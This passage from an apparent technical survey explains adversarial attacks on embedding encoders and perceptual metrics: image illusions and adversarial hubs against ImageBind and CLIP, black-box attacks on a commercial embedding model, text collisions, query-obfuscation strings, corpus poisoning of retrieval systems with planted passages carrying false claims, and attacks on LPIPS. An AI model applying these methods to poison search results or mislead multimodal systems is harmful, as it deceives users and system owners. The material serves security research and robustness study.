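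When the embeddings are close but not identical, the effect on each component depends on how sensitive it is to the difference. For vectors of length 1, a cosine of 0.96 corresponds to a distance of about 0.3. If a component's output changes by at most K per unit of distance, its output for the altered photograph is within about 0.3K of its output for the sentence. Genuine pairs in ImageBind are about 1.19 apart, and random pairs about 1.35. Components that work with embeddings from several media must already treat inputs 1.19 apart as related, so a distance of 0.3 is well within their tolerance.

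Zhang, Jha and colleagues checked this with components that were not used in the optimisation. One was a program that generates images from ImageBind embeddings. A separate image classifier assigned the attacker's label to 64% of the images generated from illusions, while it recognised only 42% of those generated from unaltered photographs. Another component was a language model that takes ImageBind embeddings as input. It described something unsafe for about two thirds of the thermal images that the attack had aligned with the text "A criminal with a gun", and for none of the unaltered images.

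The separate classifier also labeled the illusions directly. It gave 77% of them their original label, compared with 85% of the unaltered photographs, and never gave the attacker's label. The altered pictures did not look like their targets, so the error came from the encoder.

An attacker can also use a target in a medium that the application doesn't accept. For example, an app that turns photographs into spoken descriptions may not accept text, but an attacker could still give it a photograph aligned with a sentence.

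### Adversarial hubs

An illusion matches one target, but someone attacking a search system may prefer a single item that matches thousands of queries. High-dimensional spaces naturally contain some items like this, called hubs, which turn up in the results of many unrelated searches. Zhang, Suya and colleagues deliberately turned ordinary images and recordings into hubs in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024).

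They sampled a small set of queries, scaled their N embeddings to length 1 and averaged them:

c = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) / N

PGD then moved an image's embedding towards c, the average of the query embeddings. This is a sensible target because the mean cosine between a unit vector z and the query embeddings is z · c, which is greatest when z points along c. The maximum is ‖c‖, and its square is the mean cosine over all pairs of queries, so the more alike the query embeddings are, the closer one point can be to all of them.

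In ImageBind, a random text has a mean cosine of 0.219 with other texts. The centre of the texts should therefore have a mean cosine of about √0.219, or 0.47, with them, and the measured value was 0.454. Optimised images reached a mean cosine of 0.392 with the text queries. Images and their own captions average 0.311, so an optimised image is often closer to a query than the matching image is.

In the main test, 25,000 captions were used as queries to search a collection of 5,000 photographs. With pixel changes limited to 16/255, a typical adversarial hub optimised on only 100 captions ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 queries, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. Adding one adversarial hub to the collection reduced the share of queries for which ImageBind ranked a correct image first from 48.4% to 10.9%. With a limit of 8/255, the hub still ranked first for 62.8% of queries.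 When text was used to search for sounds, adversarial hubs ranked first for more than half of the queries.

Hubs were less effective when the queries were also images. On bird photographs, a hub ranked first for 4% to 20% of queries, depending on the encoder, though it reached the top ten for 67% to 91%. Zhang, Suya and colleagues suggest that this is because embeddings of the same medium cluster together. Images in ImageBind have a mean cosine similarity of 0.292 with one another but only 0.014 with random texts. To rank first in an image-to-image search, a hub must therefore be closer to the query than images that are already fairly close to it, whereas in a text-to-image search most of the other images are far from the query.

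An attacker can also build a hub for one subject by averaging only the queries about it. For groups of captions with similar meanings, such hubs ranked first for every query in their group and for 8.6% of queries overall. These narrower hubs are harder to remove. A standard correction for natural hubs lowers the scores of items that match too many queries from a bank of typical ones. With this correction, the general hub went from ranking first for 85.1% of queries to ranking first for none, but hubs built for one group still ranked first for 95.3% of their group's queries.

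### Attacks without the target's weights

Sabour and colleagues had already found that transfer was weak. On average, other classifiers also misclassified 54% of the images made for one classifier, but they usually did not assign the guide's label.

An illusion's success depended on how closely the substitute encoder was related to the target. Zhang, Jha and colleagues used two versions of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP, as substitutes: a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and a ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network. Illusions made on the transformer worked every time on ImageBind but only 1% of the time on AudioCLIP. Illusions made on the ResNet never worked on ImageBind but worked 88% of the time on AudioCLIP. Illusions optimised against both substitutes at once worked 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% of the time on AudioCLIP.

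This result is less general than it sounds because the two substitute models included a close relative of each target. ImageBind's image encoder comes from the transformer version of CLIP, and AudioCLIP's comes from the ResNet-50 version. The AudioCLIP model in this test was also only partly trained. Illusions did not transfer to the fully trained version, which had moved further from its CLIP starting point.

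Hubs optimised on a related substitute encoder did not always work on the target. Zhang, Suya and colleagues optimised hubs on three encoders and tested them on a fourth. The hubs ranked first for about 76% of queries on ImageBind and on OpenCLIP's transformer, but for only 0.1% on its ResNet, even though the related AudioCLIP was among the substitutes. The hubs did move towards the centre of the queries in the ResNet's space. But a hub ranks first only if it matches the query better than all 5,000 images do, so a partial move rarely puts it first.

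An attack can transfer more widely when the attacker uses many more substitute encoders. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) searched for a single pattern that can be added to any image to disrupt its embedding or pull it towards a chosen text. They used collections of 16, 32 and 64 CLIP-type encoders as substitutes. Each step of the search used only a quarter of the collection, favouring encoders that the current pattern fooled least and those that had rarely been used. The pattern worked on encoders outside the collection, on new datasets and on language models that take images as input, and transfer improved as the collection grew. The substitutes included both convolutional networks and transformers, so differences in architecture need not prevent transfer when the attacker can optimise against many kinds of encoder.

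An attacker who can query the target does not need gradients. Zhang, Jha and colleagues adapted Square Attack, which makes random changes to an image and keeps those that improve a score. Their score rose with similarity to the attacker's label and fell with similarity to other labels. The attack succeeded on 98% of images against ImageBind, with an average of 18,942 queries per image, and on all images against AudioCLIP, with an average of 4,112.

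They then attacked Titan, a commercial embedding model whose weights Amazon does not publish. Random search alone succeeded on 30% of images. Illusions made on substitute encoders worked on Titan only 3% of the time, but starting the search from them raised the success rate to 42%, for about $1.08 per image in fees. The test used 50 images, so the gain over random search alone is about six images and could be partly chance.

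The Titan attack also didn't produce the extremely close pairs seen in attacks that used the model's weights. The mean cosine was 0.42, compared with 0.47 for genuine pairs. That was enough to change a label, because the false label only has to score higher than the other labels, but a fixed threshold near 0.47 would have rejected many of these images. The searches stopped once the label changed, so an attacker could get closer. On ImageBind, continuing to 100,000 queries raised the mean cosine to 0.37, above the 0.29 for genuine pairs.

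Hubs were less effective in a realistic test of this kind. Zhang, Suya and colleagues used OpenCLIP as the substitute to attack an image-search application from Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. The hub ranked first for 7.5% of queries and in the top five for 31.7%.

### Newer and larger encoders

The evidence so far suggests that more training data, without adversarial training, does little to prevent such mistakes.

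Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, attacked CLIP, four adversarially trained versions of it, and Google's SigLIP, which differs from CLIP in its loss, scale and training recipe. After optimising each image towards a text target, they classified it with an independent ResNet-50. Even with a very large perturbation limit of 64/255, the target was among the classifier's top five predictions for only 1.3% of the images optimised against CLIP and the same percentage of those optimised against SigLIP.

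The figure for TeCoA, the adversarially trained version, was 29%. For comparison, mixing each photograph half and half with a real picture of the target raised the classifier's top-five rate by 32 percentage points. To deceive TeCoA, the attack often had to add something that another network could recognise as the target.

The encoder's own score did not reveal this difference. Lengthening the attack raised CLIP's mean cosine with the target from 0.49 to 0.63, but the classifier found slightly less evidence of the target. Among the images optimised against CLIP, those whose cosine rose most showed no more sign of the target than the rest. Yang and Zhou therefore advise against using the attacked encoder's score to judge whether an image has acquired the target's meaning.

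Szymkowiak and colleagues found that for SigLIP 2, as for CLIP, the linear prediction along the most sensitive direction typically failed at or below 0.0066 grey levels, the smallest change they measured. They did not try to move SigLIP 2's embeddings to a target, so this is only indirect evidence that it can be attacked in the same way.

DINOv2, which Meta trained on images alone, seems somewhat more robust. Of the seven encoders that Szymkowiak and colleagues examined, it followed the linear prediction farthest along random directions, to a median of 0.31 grey levels, compared with 0.05 for CLIP. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested detectors of AI-generated images built on several encoders and found that no attack succeeded more than 62% of the time against the one built on DINOv2. The paper attributes this to DINOv2's training, which makes it represent the structure of objects in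 detail. But a success rate of up to 62% is still high, and changing a detector's classification is a different task from reaching a chosen embedding. Neither result shows how DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, would respond to a targeted attack.

Changing the architecture has not solved the problem either. Some recent models convert an image into a sequence of discrete codes before embedding it. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) reports that the models of this kind it tested had no robustness at perturbation limits of 2/255 and 4/255 until the part that produces the codes was adversarially trained.

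Scale does seem to help when combined with adversarial training. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) fitted different image encoders to LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, and scored its captions before and after attacks. Attacks limited to 4/255 cut the score from 121 to 13 with ordinary CLIP, from 77 to 53 with a small adversarially trained transformer, and from 108 to 96 with AdvXL-G, a much larger adversarially trained encoder. At 8/255, the small transformer scored 29 and AdvXL-G scored 72. These tests measured captions rather than distances between embeddings, and the encoders may differ in more than size.

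## Writing text whose embedding matches a chosen target

PGD works on images because pixel values can change by small amounts, but words can't change this way. An encoder first splits a text into tokens and looks up a learned vector for each one in a table. The gradient predicts how the similarity score would change if one of these vectors moved slightly, but the moved vector is no longer in the table, and the nearest entry is normally the original token. Trying every text is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 texts of 20 tokens.

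Tokenisation adds another obstacle. The attacker optimises a list of tokens but has to publish ordinary text, which the encoder may split differently. For example, the encoder may read the tokens "net" and "work" as the single token "network", which has a different vector. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2024) found in *GASLITEing the Retrieval* that this was the main reason an earlier attack sometimes did worse than copying the query into the text.

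### Searching without small steps

One solution is to let each position in the text hold a mixture of words. Song and colleagues give position t a list of scores zₜ, one for each word in the vocabulary, and turn them into probabilities:

cₜ = softmax(zₜ / τ)

The softmax function makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. A lower temperature τ puts more of the total on the highest-scoring word. If a position is 70% "river" and 30% "bank", the encoder receives 0.7 times the vector for "river" plus 0.3 times the vector for "bank". These proportions can change gradually, so gradient ascent works on them.

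Song and colleagues then turn the mixtures into real words with beam search. Picking the most likely word at every position works poorly because it ignores the neighbouring words. Beam search goes from left to right. At each position, it tries the most likely words, scores each one with the later positions still as mixtures, and keeps the best few partial texts. Song and colleagues then convert the finished text back into mixtures that put most of the weight on the chosen words, and repeat the process until the score stops rising.

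Another approach keeps real words throughout and uses the gradient only to suggest replacements. It goes back to HotFlip, a 2018 method for attacking text classifiers. If e_w is the vector of the current token and g is the gradient of the score with respect to it, replacing the token with another token v should change the score by about

(e_v − e_w) · g

Suppose e_w = (1, 0) and g = (−1, 2). A token with the vector (0, 1) has an estimated gain of 3, one with (2, 1) has a gain of 1, and one with (1, −1) has a loss of 2. A single gradient calculation provides this estimate for every token at every position. For a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 2.5 million possible swaps. A linear estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a token is a large one, so stronger methods use the estimates to shortlist swaps, compute the true score of each resulting text, and keep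 the best.

An attacker can also work without gradients by changing tokens at random and keeping the changes that raise the similarity to the target. Square Attack uses the same kind of random search on images. Many of the changes don't raise the similarity, but testing each one requires only the encoder's output.

### The first semantic collisions

*Adversarial Semantic Collisions* tested the mixture method in 2020 on fine-tuned versions of the language models BERT and RoBERTa. When the collisions were allowed to be nonsense, a model for detecting duplicate questions on Quora classified them as paraphrases with 97% confidence on average. In document search, inserting colliding sentences into irrelevant news articles moved the articles' median rank from 1,000 to about 10. A model for selecting the best reply in a conversation ranked the nonsense first 99% of the time.

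One target was the question "Does cannabis oil cure cancer? Or are the sellers hoaxing?" The model classified "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince" as a paraphrase of it with at least 99% confidence. To keep collisions unrelated to their targets, Song and colleagues banned the target's content words and the 500 to 2,000 words that the attacked model scored as most similar to the target. Some related words still appeared, such as "Seller" and "marijuana".

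They also compared the collisions with their targets using BERTScore, which gave collisions negative scores on average and genuine matches positive ones. But BERTScore is itself a learned similarity metric, so human ratings would have been better evidence, although the mortgage text is clearly not a paraphrase of its target.

Only some of these results are about embeddings. The paraphrase and document models read both texts together and return a score, so they have no separate embeddings to collide. The reply task is more relevant because one of its two models embeds the conversation and the reply separately, then takes the inner product of the two vectors. That model ranked nonsense first 99.8% of the time.

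### Meaningless strings that stand in for a question

Search systems now mostly use general-purpose encoders, which have the same weakness. In *Query Obfuscation with Embedding-Optimized Noise (EON)*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2026) replaced ordinary questions with strings of 64 short symbols and checked whether a search returned the same result.

The string starts as 64 colons, and each symbol can become a letter, a digit, another punctuation mark, or a pair of letters or digits. In each of 50,000 attempts, the program replaces one symbol at random, embeds the new string, and keeps the change only if the cosine similarity to the question's embedding rises. It uses no gradients and has no access to the collection the string will later search, so it can't optimize for a particular result. For a question about booking a flight from JFK airport, the finished string began "T D th oc : ot : gt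 ai", and it retrieved the same flight-booking tool as the question.

The table shows how often a string retrieved the same top result as the question it replaced. CLINC150 tests whether a system can recognise which of 150 intents a user has. In BFCL the system chooses a software tool, in SciFact it looks for scientific papers relevant to a claim, and in LongMemEval it searches records of past conversations. BGE-base and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B are open text encoders. The last two columns are controls, one using the same symbols in a different order and the other using unoptimised random symbols.

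| Test and encoder | Mean cosine with the question | Same top result | Same, after shuffling | Same, random string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150, BGE-base | 0.85 | 89.1% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| CLINC150, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.91 | 82.7% | 8.7% | 1.0% |
| BFCL, BGE-base | 0.85 | 70.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% |
| LongMemEval, BGE-base | 0.82 | 62.2% | 16.5% | 0.2% |
| SciFact, BGE-base | 0.83 | 53.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |
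| LongMemEval, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 0.79 | 37.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% |

The random strings almost never worked, so the encoders weren't sending all gibberish to the same place. Shuffling the symbols made the match much worse, so their order matters. But shuffled strings still did much better than random ones, so part of the match comes from which symbols are present.

Some of those symbols are recognisable pieces of words, such as "mu", "lk" and "cu" in the string for "Is Milk and Mucus a Myth?" The rules allowed these fragments because they banned only whole words of three or more letters from the question. When Gupta and colleagues restricted the strings to single characters, the share with the same top result fell from 89% to 43% on CLINC150 and from 53% to 16% on SciFact, though this was still far better than chance. The strings are meaningless to a reader, but the fragments probably carry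 information about the original words that the encoder can use.

The cosines are hard to interpret without the random strings as a baseline. On CLINC150, random strings had a mean cosine of 0.50 with the questions in BGE-base but only 0.11 in another encoder, Jina v5 Nano. Optimised strings reached only 0.78 in Jina v5 Nano but kept the top result 90% of the time. Strings in BGE-base kept it about as often at a cosine of 0.85.

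A string can retrieve a result without being especially close to it. On CLINC150 with BGE-base, 80% of the strings were further from the winning intent than the original question was, and 89% of those strings still retrieved it. The scores of the competing intents usually didn't change enough for one of them to overtake it. Gupta and colleagues also derive a limit on how much any item's score can change, and this limit depends only on the cosine between the string and the question.

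This helps explain why SciFact was harder than CLINC150 even though the cosines were similar. In a collection of scientific papers, many score close to the top result, so a small change in the scores can reorder them. The original top paper was still among the string's first five results 80% of the time.

A string can retrieve the same item as the original question and still be wrong, because the question itself may have retrieved the wrong item. On CLINC150, BGE-base ranked the correct intent first for 93.6% of the real questions and 87.5% of the strings. On LongMemEval, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B ranked the correct record first for 56.2% of the questions and 19.9% of the strings.

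The attack takes little compute for anyone who can run the encoder. Making 500 strings for BGE-base took 67.5 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or about eight seconds per string. On CLINC150, 2,000 attempts per string were enough to keep the top result 68% of the time.

The same procedure works on images and provides a first targeted test of DINOv3. Gupta and colleagues started from a blank white picture and changed one colour value of one pixel at a time. After 50,000 attempts, the pictures' mean cosine similarity to their target photographs was only 0.51, but they retrieved the same top photograph as their targets 37% of the time. That rate was 28% after 25,000 attempts, so a longer search would probably have done better.

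### One text that matches many queries

An attacker who wants to plant a text in a search collection usually doesn't know exactly what people will type, so the text has to be close to many queries at once, like the adversarial hubs made from images. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, called this attack corpus poisoning. They started with a random 50-token passage from the collection and made 5,000 HotFlip-style replacements to increase its average inner product with a sample of queries. To make several passages, they grouped queries with similar embeddings and wrote one passage for each group.

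An encoder counted as fooled on a query if at least one planted passage appeared among the first 20 results. On Natural Questions, a set of real questions with a collection of 2.6 million passages, a single planted passage fooled the encoder Contriever on 84.2% of queries that the attacker had not seen. Fifty passages written for these questions also fooled it on 94.1% of queries in a collection about finance.

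Other encoders were much harder to attack. One passage fooled a version of Contriever fine-tuned for search on only 0.5% of questions, and DPR, an older search encoder, on none. With 50 passages, the rates rose to 80.9% for the fine-tuned Contriever and 18.8% for DPR. Every encoder that Zhong and colleagues tested with 500 passages failed on at least half of the questions.

Contriever's weakness comes partly from its similarity measure. It ranks passages by inner product, and if c is the average query embedding, a passage with the embedding p has an average score of

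c · p = ‖c‖ ‖p‖ cos(c, p)

When the similarity score is an inner product, the attacker can raise it by increasing the norm of the passage's embedding, without bringing the embedding's direction closer to the queries. This doesn't work with cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the norm. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that passages that succeeded against inner-product encoders had embeddings with unusually large norms. Results on Contriever, which uses inner products, therefore overstate the danger to systems that use cosine similarity, although some other inner-product encoders were much harder to attack than Contriever.

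Zhong and colleagues' attack failed completely against BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that scores documents by the query words they contain. The attack produced passages such as the word "what" repeated 50 times, and none of them worked.

Ben-Tov and Sharif developed a stronger method, GASLITE, and tested it on nine encoders. It averages the gradient over many slightly different versions of the text, replaces several tokens in each round, and rejects any text that the encoder would split into different tokens. Removing any one of these improvements reduced its success by 5% to 16%. GASLITE also averages the query embeddings before the search begins, so the amount of computation in each round doesn't grow with the number of queries.

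The attack was much less successful when the queries were more varied. In a collection of 8.8 million passages, a text written for one known query ranked first every time on all nine encoders. For unseen queries about one subject, such as Harry Potter, planting ten passages got at least one into the top ten more than half the time, on average, on six of the nine encoders. For queries on any subject, planting even 100 passages got at least one into the top ten only 5% to 20% of the time on most encoders.

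As with image hubs, the more varied the queries, the lower the mean cosine that any one text can have with them. To see how close GASLITE came to this limit, Ben-Tov and Sharif simulated an ideal attack by placing vectors exactly at the averages of the query groups, without finding words that produce them. Against queries about one subject, GASLITE's texts achieved most of the success of these ideal vectors on every encoder. Having to use real words therefore gave encoders of this size, about 110 million parameters, little protection, and the spread of the queries mattered more.

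An encoder's geometry may matter for the same reason. GASLITE succeeded more often against E5 than against MiniLM, although both use cosine similarity. Even random pairs of texts have high cosine similarity in E5, so its embeddings occupy a narrow part of the space and one passage can be close to more of them. Across the encoders that use cosine similarity, success tended to rise with the average similarity of random pairs. This is a correlation among a few encoders, and nobody has shown that spreading the embeddings out would stop the attack.

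The newest encoders may be somewhat harder to attack with older methods. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025) cut the time needed to write a passage from four hours to 15 minutes, but found that the attack was less effective against more advanced encoders and performed poorly without access to the target encoder. But HotFlip is a weak method, so its failures are not good evidence that an encoder is safe. GASLITE's passages ranked in the top ten every time for single queries against three more recent encoders, including Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and did only slightly worse than usual on subject-wide queries against the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella.

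### The cost of fluency or a message

A string of symbols may be enough to match the target, but a spammer also needs text that people can read, and a propagandist needs text that makes a particular claim. Each added requirement leaves the attacker fewer texts to choose from.

For fluency, Song and colleagues added a second term to the score that the search maximises:

(1 − β) · S(x, c) + β · log P(c)

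S(x, c) is the similarity between the target x and the collision c, and P(c) is the probability that a language model assigns to c. A larger β produces more natural text but gives similarity less weight. The fluent version builds the text one word at a time, choosing among words to which the language model assigns high probability.

To make each passage carry a message, Zhong and colleagues started it with a fixed false claim that the government is poisoning people with chemtrails, and optimised only the words after it. The table compares results with and without these constraints.

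| Test | Nonsense allowed | Added demand | Success with the demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues: Quora paraphrase accepted | 97.3% | Fluent | 88.8% |
| Song and colleagues: reply ranked first, separate embeddings | 99.8% | Fluent | 86.0% |
| Song and colleagues: sentence chosen first for a summary | 99.4% | Fluent | 30.4% |
| Song and colleagues: irrelevant article reaches the top ten | 49.9% | Fluent | 12.3% |
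| Zhong and colleagues: one passage against Contriever | 84.2% | Carries the claim | 11.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues: ten passages against Contriever | 98.1% | Carries the claim | 59.6% |

Requiring fluent text made collisions slightly less effective when the target was a question or a conversation, and much less effective in summarising and document search. Song and colleagues suggest that the document queries were harder because they were short phrases with narrow meanings. On another paraphrase dataset, fluent collisions did as well as nonsensical ones (98.6% against 97.8%).

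However, the probability a language model assigns to text is a poor measure of its fluency. Some of Song and colleagues' collisions ended in long runs of common words, such as "to to to to", which language models rate as likely but no reader would call natural. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov (2024), in *Adversarial Decoding*, addressed this by asking a language model directly whether the text was readable. Their method uses beam search, with one language model proposing each next word. It ranks the candidates by their similarity to the target queries and by how much more likely a model is to answer "Yes" than "No" when asked about readability. The method needs only the encoder's output and writes a document in under two minutes.

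How much a message weakens the attack also depends on the method and on how much text the attacker can add. GASLITE kept a fixed message at the start of every passage and added 100 optimised tokens. In MiniLM, the message alone had a mean cosine of 0.02 with the target query. Copying the query after the message raised this to 0.62, and the optimised ending raised it to 0.97. The message therefore hardly constrained the attack on a single known query. The large drop in Zhong and colleagues' results came from a weaker method that also had to match a wide range of queries.

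In a more realistic test, Ben-Tov and Sharif invented a phone brand advertised as deleting your most important photos. Ten plain copies of the advertisement never reached the top ten results for unseen questions about buying a phone. Ten copies with optimised endings put the brand in the top ten for 76% of the questions, about as often as the iPhone, which was mentioned in about 115,000 passages.

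These endings were gibberish, but Ben-Tov and Sharif also made more fluent versions by adding the language model's probability to the score or by limiting the ending to ten tokens. Against E5, those versions kept most of the original attack's success. An attacker can therefore include a message and keep the text somewhat fluent, at least when targeting queries about one subject.

### Better search methods and larger encoders

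Researchers have usually tested these methods on different encoders and with different amounts of compute, so their results are hard to compare. *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) compared 14 methods, giving all of them the same compute limit on each encoder. Each method added 30 tokens to a passage containing a fixed message, aiming to bring the passage's embedding close to the average embedding of the queries about one subject. The test covered eight subjects and four encoders: MiniLM, E5, and the Qwen3-Embedding models with 0.6 and 8 billion parameters.

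The best three methods were PAL, MAC and GCG, with average ranks of 2.31, 2.48 and 3.14 out of 14. The differences between them were not statistically significant. GCG uses the gradient to list 256 promising tokens for each position, tries 512 random swaps from these lists, and keeps the best text. MAC also uses gradients from earlier steps, while PAL changes how the swaps are sampled. All three first appeared in research on making chatbots ignore their safety training.

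GASLITE finished behind them, even though its developers had designed it for this task. It may do better with tuning, because they ran it with settings from a test on language models, including gradients averaged over 10 versions of the text instead of the 50 in their earlier work. Methods that brought the passage's embedding closer to the queries also tended to get passages into the top ten for unseen queries more often (rank correlation 0.95).

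Gradients help less than this ranking suggests. In the language-model test, which ranked the 14 methods in nearly the same order, a version of PAL that replaced the gradient with random numbers did about as well as GCG. Gupta and colleagues also found that random mutation beat a HotFlip-style search with the same number of attempts. On CLINC150 with BGE-base, random mutation kept the top result 89% of the time, compared with 76% for the HotFlip-style search. The gradient gives only a rough estimate of the effect of swapping a whole word, so testing many candidates can matter more than choosing them well.

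Gupta and colleagues tested whether larger encoders are harder to fool, using three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding. On CLINC150, their strings kept the top result 82.7% of the time with 0.6 billion parameters, 90.6% with 4 billion and 92.6% with 8 billion. On SciFact, the rates were 60.3%, 62.0% and 67.7%. The larger encoders were also better at finding the correct result for ordinary questions, so greater accuracy did not make them more resistant to the attack.

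An attacker can also succeed without the encoder's weights if its owner sells access to its embeddings. Ben-Tov and Sharif wrote ten passages by random search, using only the vectors returned by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and added them to a collection of 8 million. Most unseen queries about Harry Potter then returned at least one of these passages in the top ten results. The researchers tested only this subject on the OpenAI model, so the success rate could be quite different for other subjects.

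## Attacks on perceptual image metrics

CLIP condenses a picture into one vector, which works well for matching photographs to captions. Measuring how much blur or compression has changed a picture requires finer detail, so most perceptual metrics compare a neural network's features at several layers and at every position. Attackers can cause false matches and false mismatches in these metrics too.

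### How LPIPS computes a distance

The most widely used of these metrics is LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*. It compares two images in five steps:

1. Pass both images through a network trained to classify photographs, such as AlexNet or VGG, and record the features at several layers. Each layer produces a grid of positions, with one number per channel at each position.
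2. At each position, scale the list of channel values to length 1.
3. Subtract one image's scaled list from the other's, and multiply each difference by a weight for that channel.
4. Square the weighted differences and add them up, which gives one number per position.
5. Average these numbers over the positions in each layer, then add up the layers.

As a formula:

d(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ₗᵢⱼ − ŷₗᵢⱼ)‖²

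Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l's grid, x̂ₗᵢⱼ and ŷₗᵢⱼ are the scaled lists at position (i, j), wₗ is the list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

For example, suppose a layer has a 2 × 2 grid and two channels with weights 1 and 0.5. At one position the features are (3, 4) for one image and (4, 3) for the other, and at the other three positions they are equal. Scaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The weighted difference is (−0.2, 0.1), and its squares sum to 0.05. Averaged over the four positions, this adds 0.0125 to the distance. If the second image's features were (6, 8) instead of (4, 3), the layer would add nothing, because scaling discards the overall strength of the response.

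The weights come from human answers to 2AFC questions about 64×64-pixel image patches. Zhang, Isola and colleagues distorted each patch in two different ways. The distortions included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the typical errors of image-processing networks. The training set had about 151,000 triplets, each consisting of a patch and its two distorted versions, with two answers per triplet.

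For each triplet, LPIPS computes the distances d₀ and d₁ from the original to the two versions. A small extra network G turns this pair of distances into a predicted probability that people choose the second version. If h is the share of people who actually chose it, the loss is

−h log G(d₀, d₁) − (1 − h) log(1 − G(d₀, d₁))

Training lowers this loss by adjusting G and the channel weights, while the classifier stays fixed. After every step, the program sets any negative weight to zero, because a negative weight would make two images count as closer the more they differed in that channel. In the AlexNet version, about half of the weights ended at zero, including 80% of those in the first layer.

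On the full set of tests, the AlexNet version of LPIPS agreed with people 69.8% of the time. Pixel-by-pixel L2 distance scored 63.2%, and SSIM, an older formula that compares brightness, contrast and structure, scored 63.1%. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time, so LPIPS came fairly close to the human level. AlexNet's features scored 68.9% when all the weights were equal, so most of the improvement over L2 came from these features, and fitting the weights to human answers added less than one point.

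### DISTS and DreamSim

LPIPS compares features position by position, so it can give a large distance between two photographs of the same lawn that look alike but have every blade of grass in a different place. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) presents DISTS, a metric designed to tolerate such differences. For each channel of VGG, DISTS compares the two images' average values, which capture texture, and measures how closely their values vary together across positions, which captures structure. Ding and colleagues fitted the weights on these comparisons to human quality ratings and to pairs of patches cut from the same texture. On their own texture test, DISTS's rankings correlated with people's at 0.91, compared with 0.39 for LPIPS.

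DISTS also includes the raw pixels as an extra layer, so only identical images have a distance of zero. This rules out exact collisions but not near ones. To show why the pixels matter, Ding and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to minimise each metric's distance to a photograph. Minimising DISTS recovered the photograph. Minimising LPIPS recovered most of it but left visible flaws, and the results were very poor for two metrics that discard more information. The test is in effect a search for free collisions, although they illustrated it with only one photograph.

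Fu, Tamir and colleagues (2023) built DreamSim to compare whole images rather than patches. They used an image generator to make 20,000 triplets of related pictures that differed in pose, layout, colour or number of objects, and chose ones on which people consistently agreed. They then fine-tuned large vision models on people's choices. DreamSim agreed with people 96.16% of the time on this kind of image, though an attack can reduce this agreement to 0.5%.

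Researchers still rely on DreamSim for ordinary comparisons. *Learning a Maximum Entropy Model for Visual Textures using Diffusion* (2026) tested whether metrics rate two crops of a real texture as more similar than a real crop and a generated imitation. DreamSim did so more consistently than LPIPS and DISTS. One of the generators works by matching statistics of VGG features, which may have put VGG-based metrics at a disadvantage.

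### Two attacks on LPIPS

The attacks on CLIP and ImageBind kept a picture's appearance nearly fixed and moved its embedding. Kettunen and colleagues first did the reverse, changing the appearance while holding the LPIPS distance nearly fixed. Given a source image a and an unrelated target image b, they searched for an image x that solves

minimise ‖x − b‖² subject to d(a, x) ≤ ε

The limit ε was the LPIPS distance between the source image a and a slightly noisy copy of it. With the VGG version of LPIPS, the final images for 30 photographs were on average 16.2 times as far from the source in L2 distance as the noisy copy was. The version built on SqueezeNet, a smaller classifier, did little better at 15.2, while the ratio for E-LPIPS, the paper's hardened metric, was 3.0.

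A large L2 distance doesn't prove that people would notice the change, but the example images that Kettunen and colleagues published for LPIPS look very different from their sources, so they are false matches. A system would accept them if its LPIPS threshold were loose enough to accept a slightly noisy copy of the original.

The second attack looked for a false mismatch:

maximise d(a, x) subject to ‖a − x‖² ≤ ε

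Here ε limits the change to the pixels. Kettunen and colleagues divided the resulting distances by the mean distance between different images in their set, so an unrelated photograph scores 1 on average. The attacked images looked almost the same as the originals but scored 3.12 on the VGG version of LPIPS and 1.74 on the SqueezeNet version, both higher than the score of a typical unrelated photograph. On E-LPIPS they scored 0.63, which is still more than half the typical distance to an unrelated photograph, and the changes needed to reach that score were easier to see.

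These errors can arise without an attacker when a program optimises an image to lower its LPIPS distance. Kettunen and colleagues made ten noisy copies of a picture and searched for the image with the smallest total squared distance to all of them. Under LPIPS, the result looked even less like the copies than their pixel average did. They also trained networks to denoise and enlarge photographs, using LPIPS as the loss. The results were usually only slightly worse than with E-LPIPS, but some network designs converged to strange solutions, which never happened with E-LPIPS.

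### Reversing choices on which people agree

A distance of 0.2 can be large on one metric and small on another, so comparing how far an attack moves each score isn't very informative. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, instead counted how often an attack reversed which of two images a metric rated closer to a reference image. From the test data Zhang, Isola and colleagues collected for LPIPS, they kept the 12,227 triplets on which all five human judges chose the same image. They then altered the image the metric rated closer until the metric rated the other one closer.

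Let s be the distance from the reference to the preferred image and s′ the distance to the other image. The attack lowers the ratio

s′ / (s′ + s)

If s is 0.1 and s′ is 0.3, the ratio starts at 0.75, and the choice reverses when it falls below 0.5. Ghildyal and Liu used four methods:

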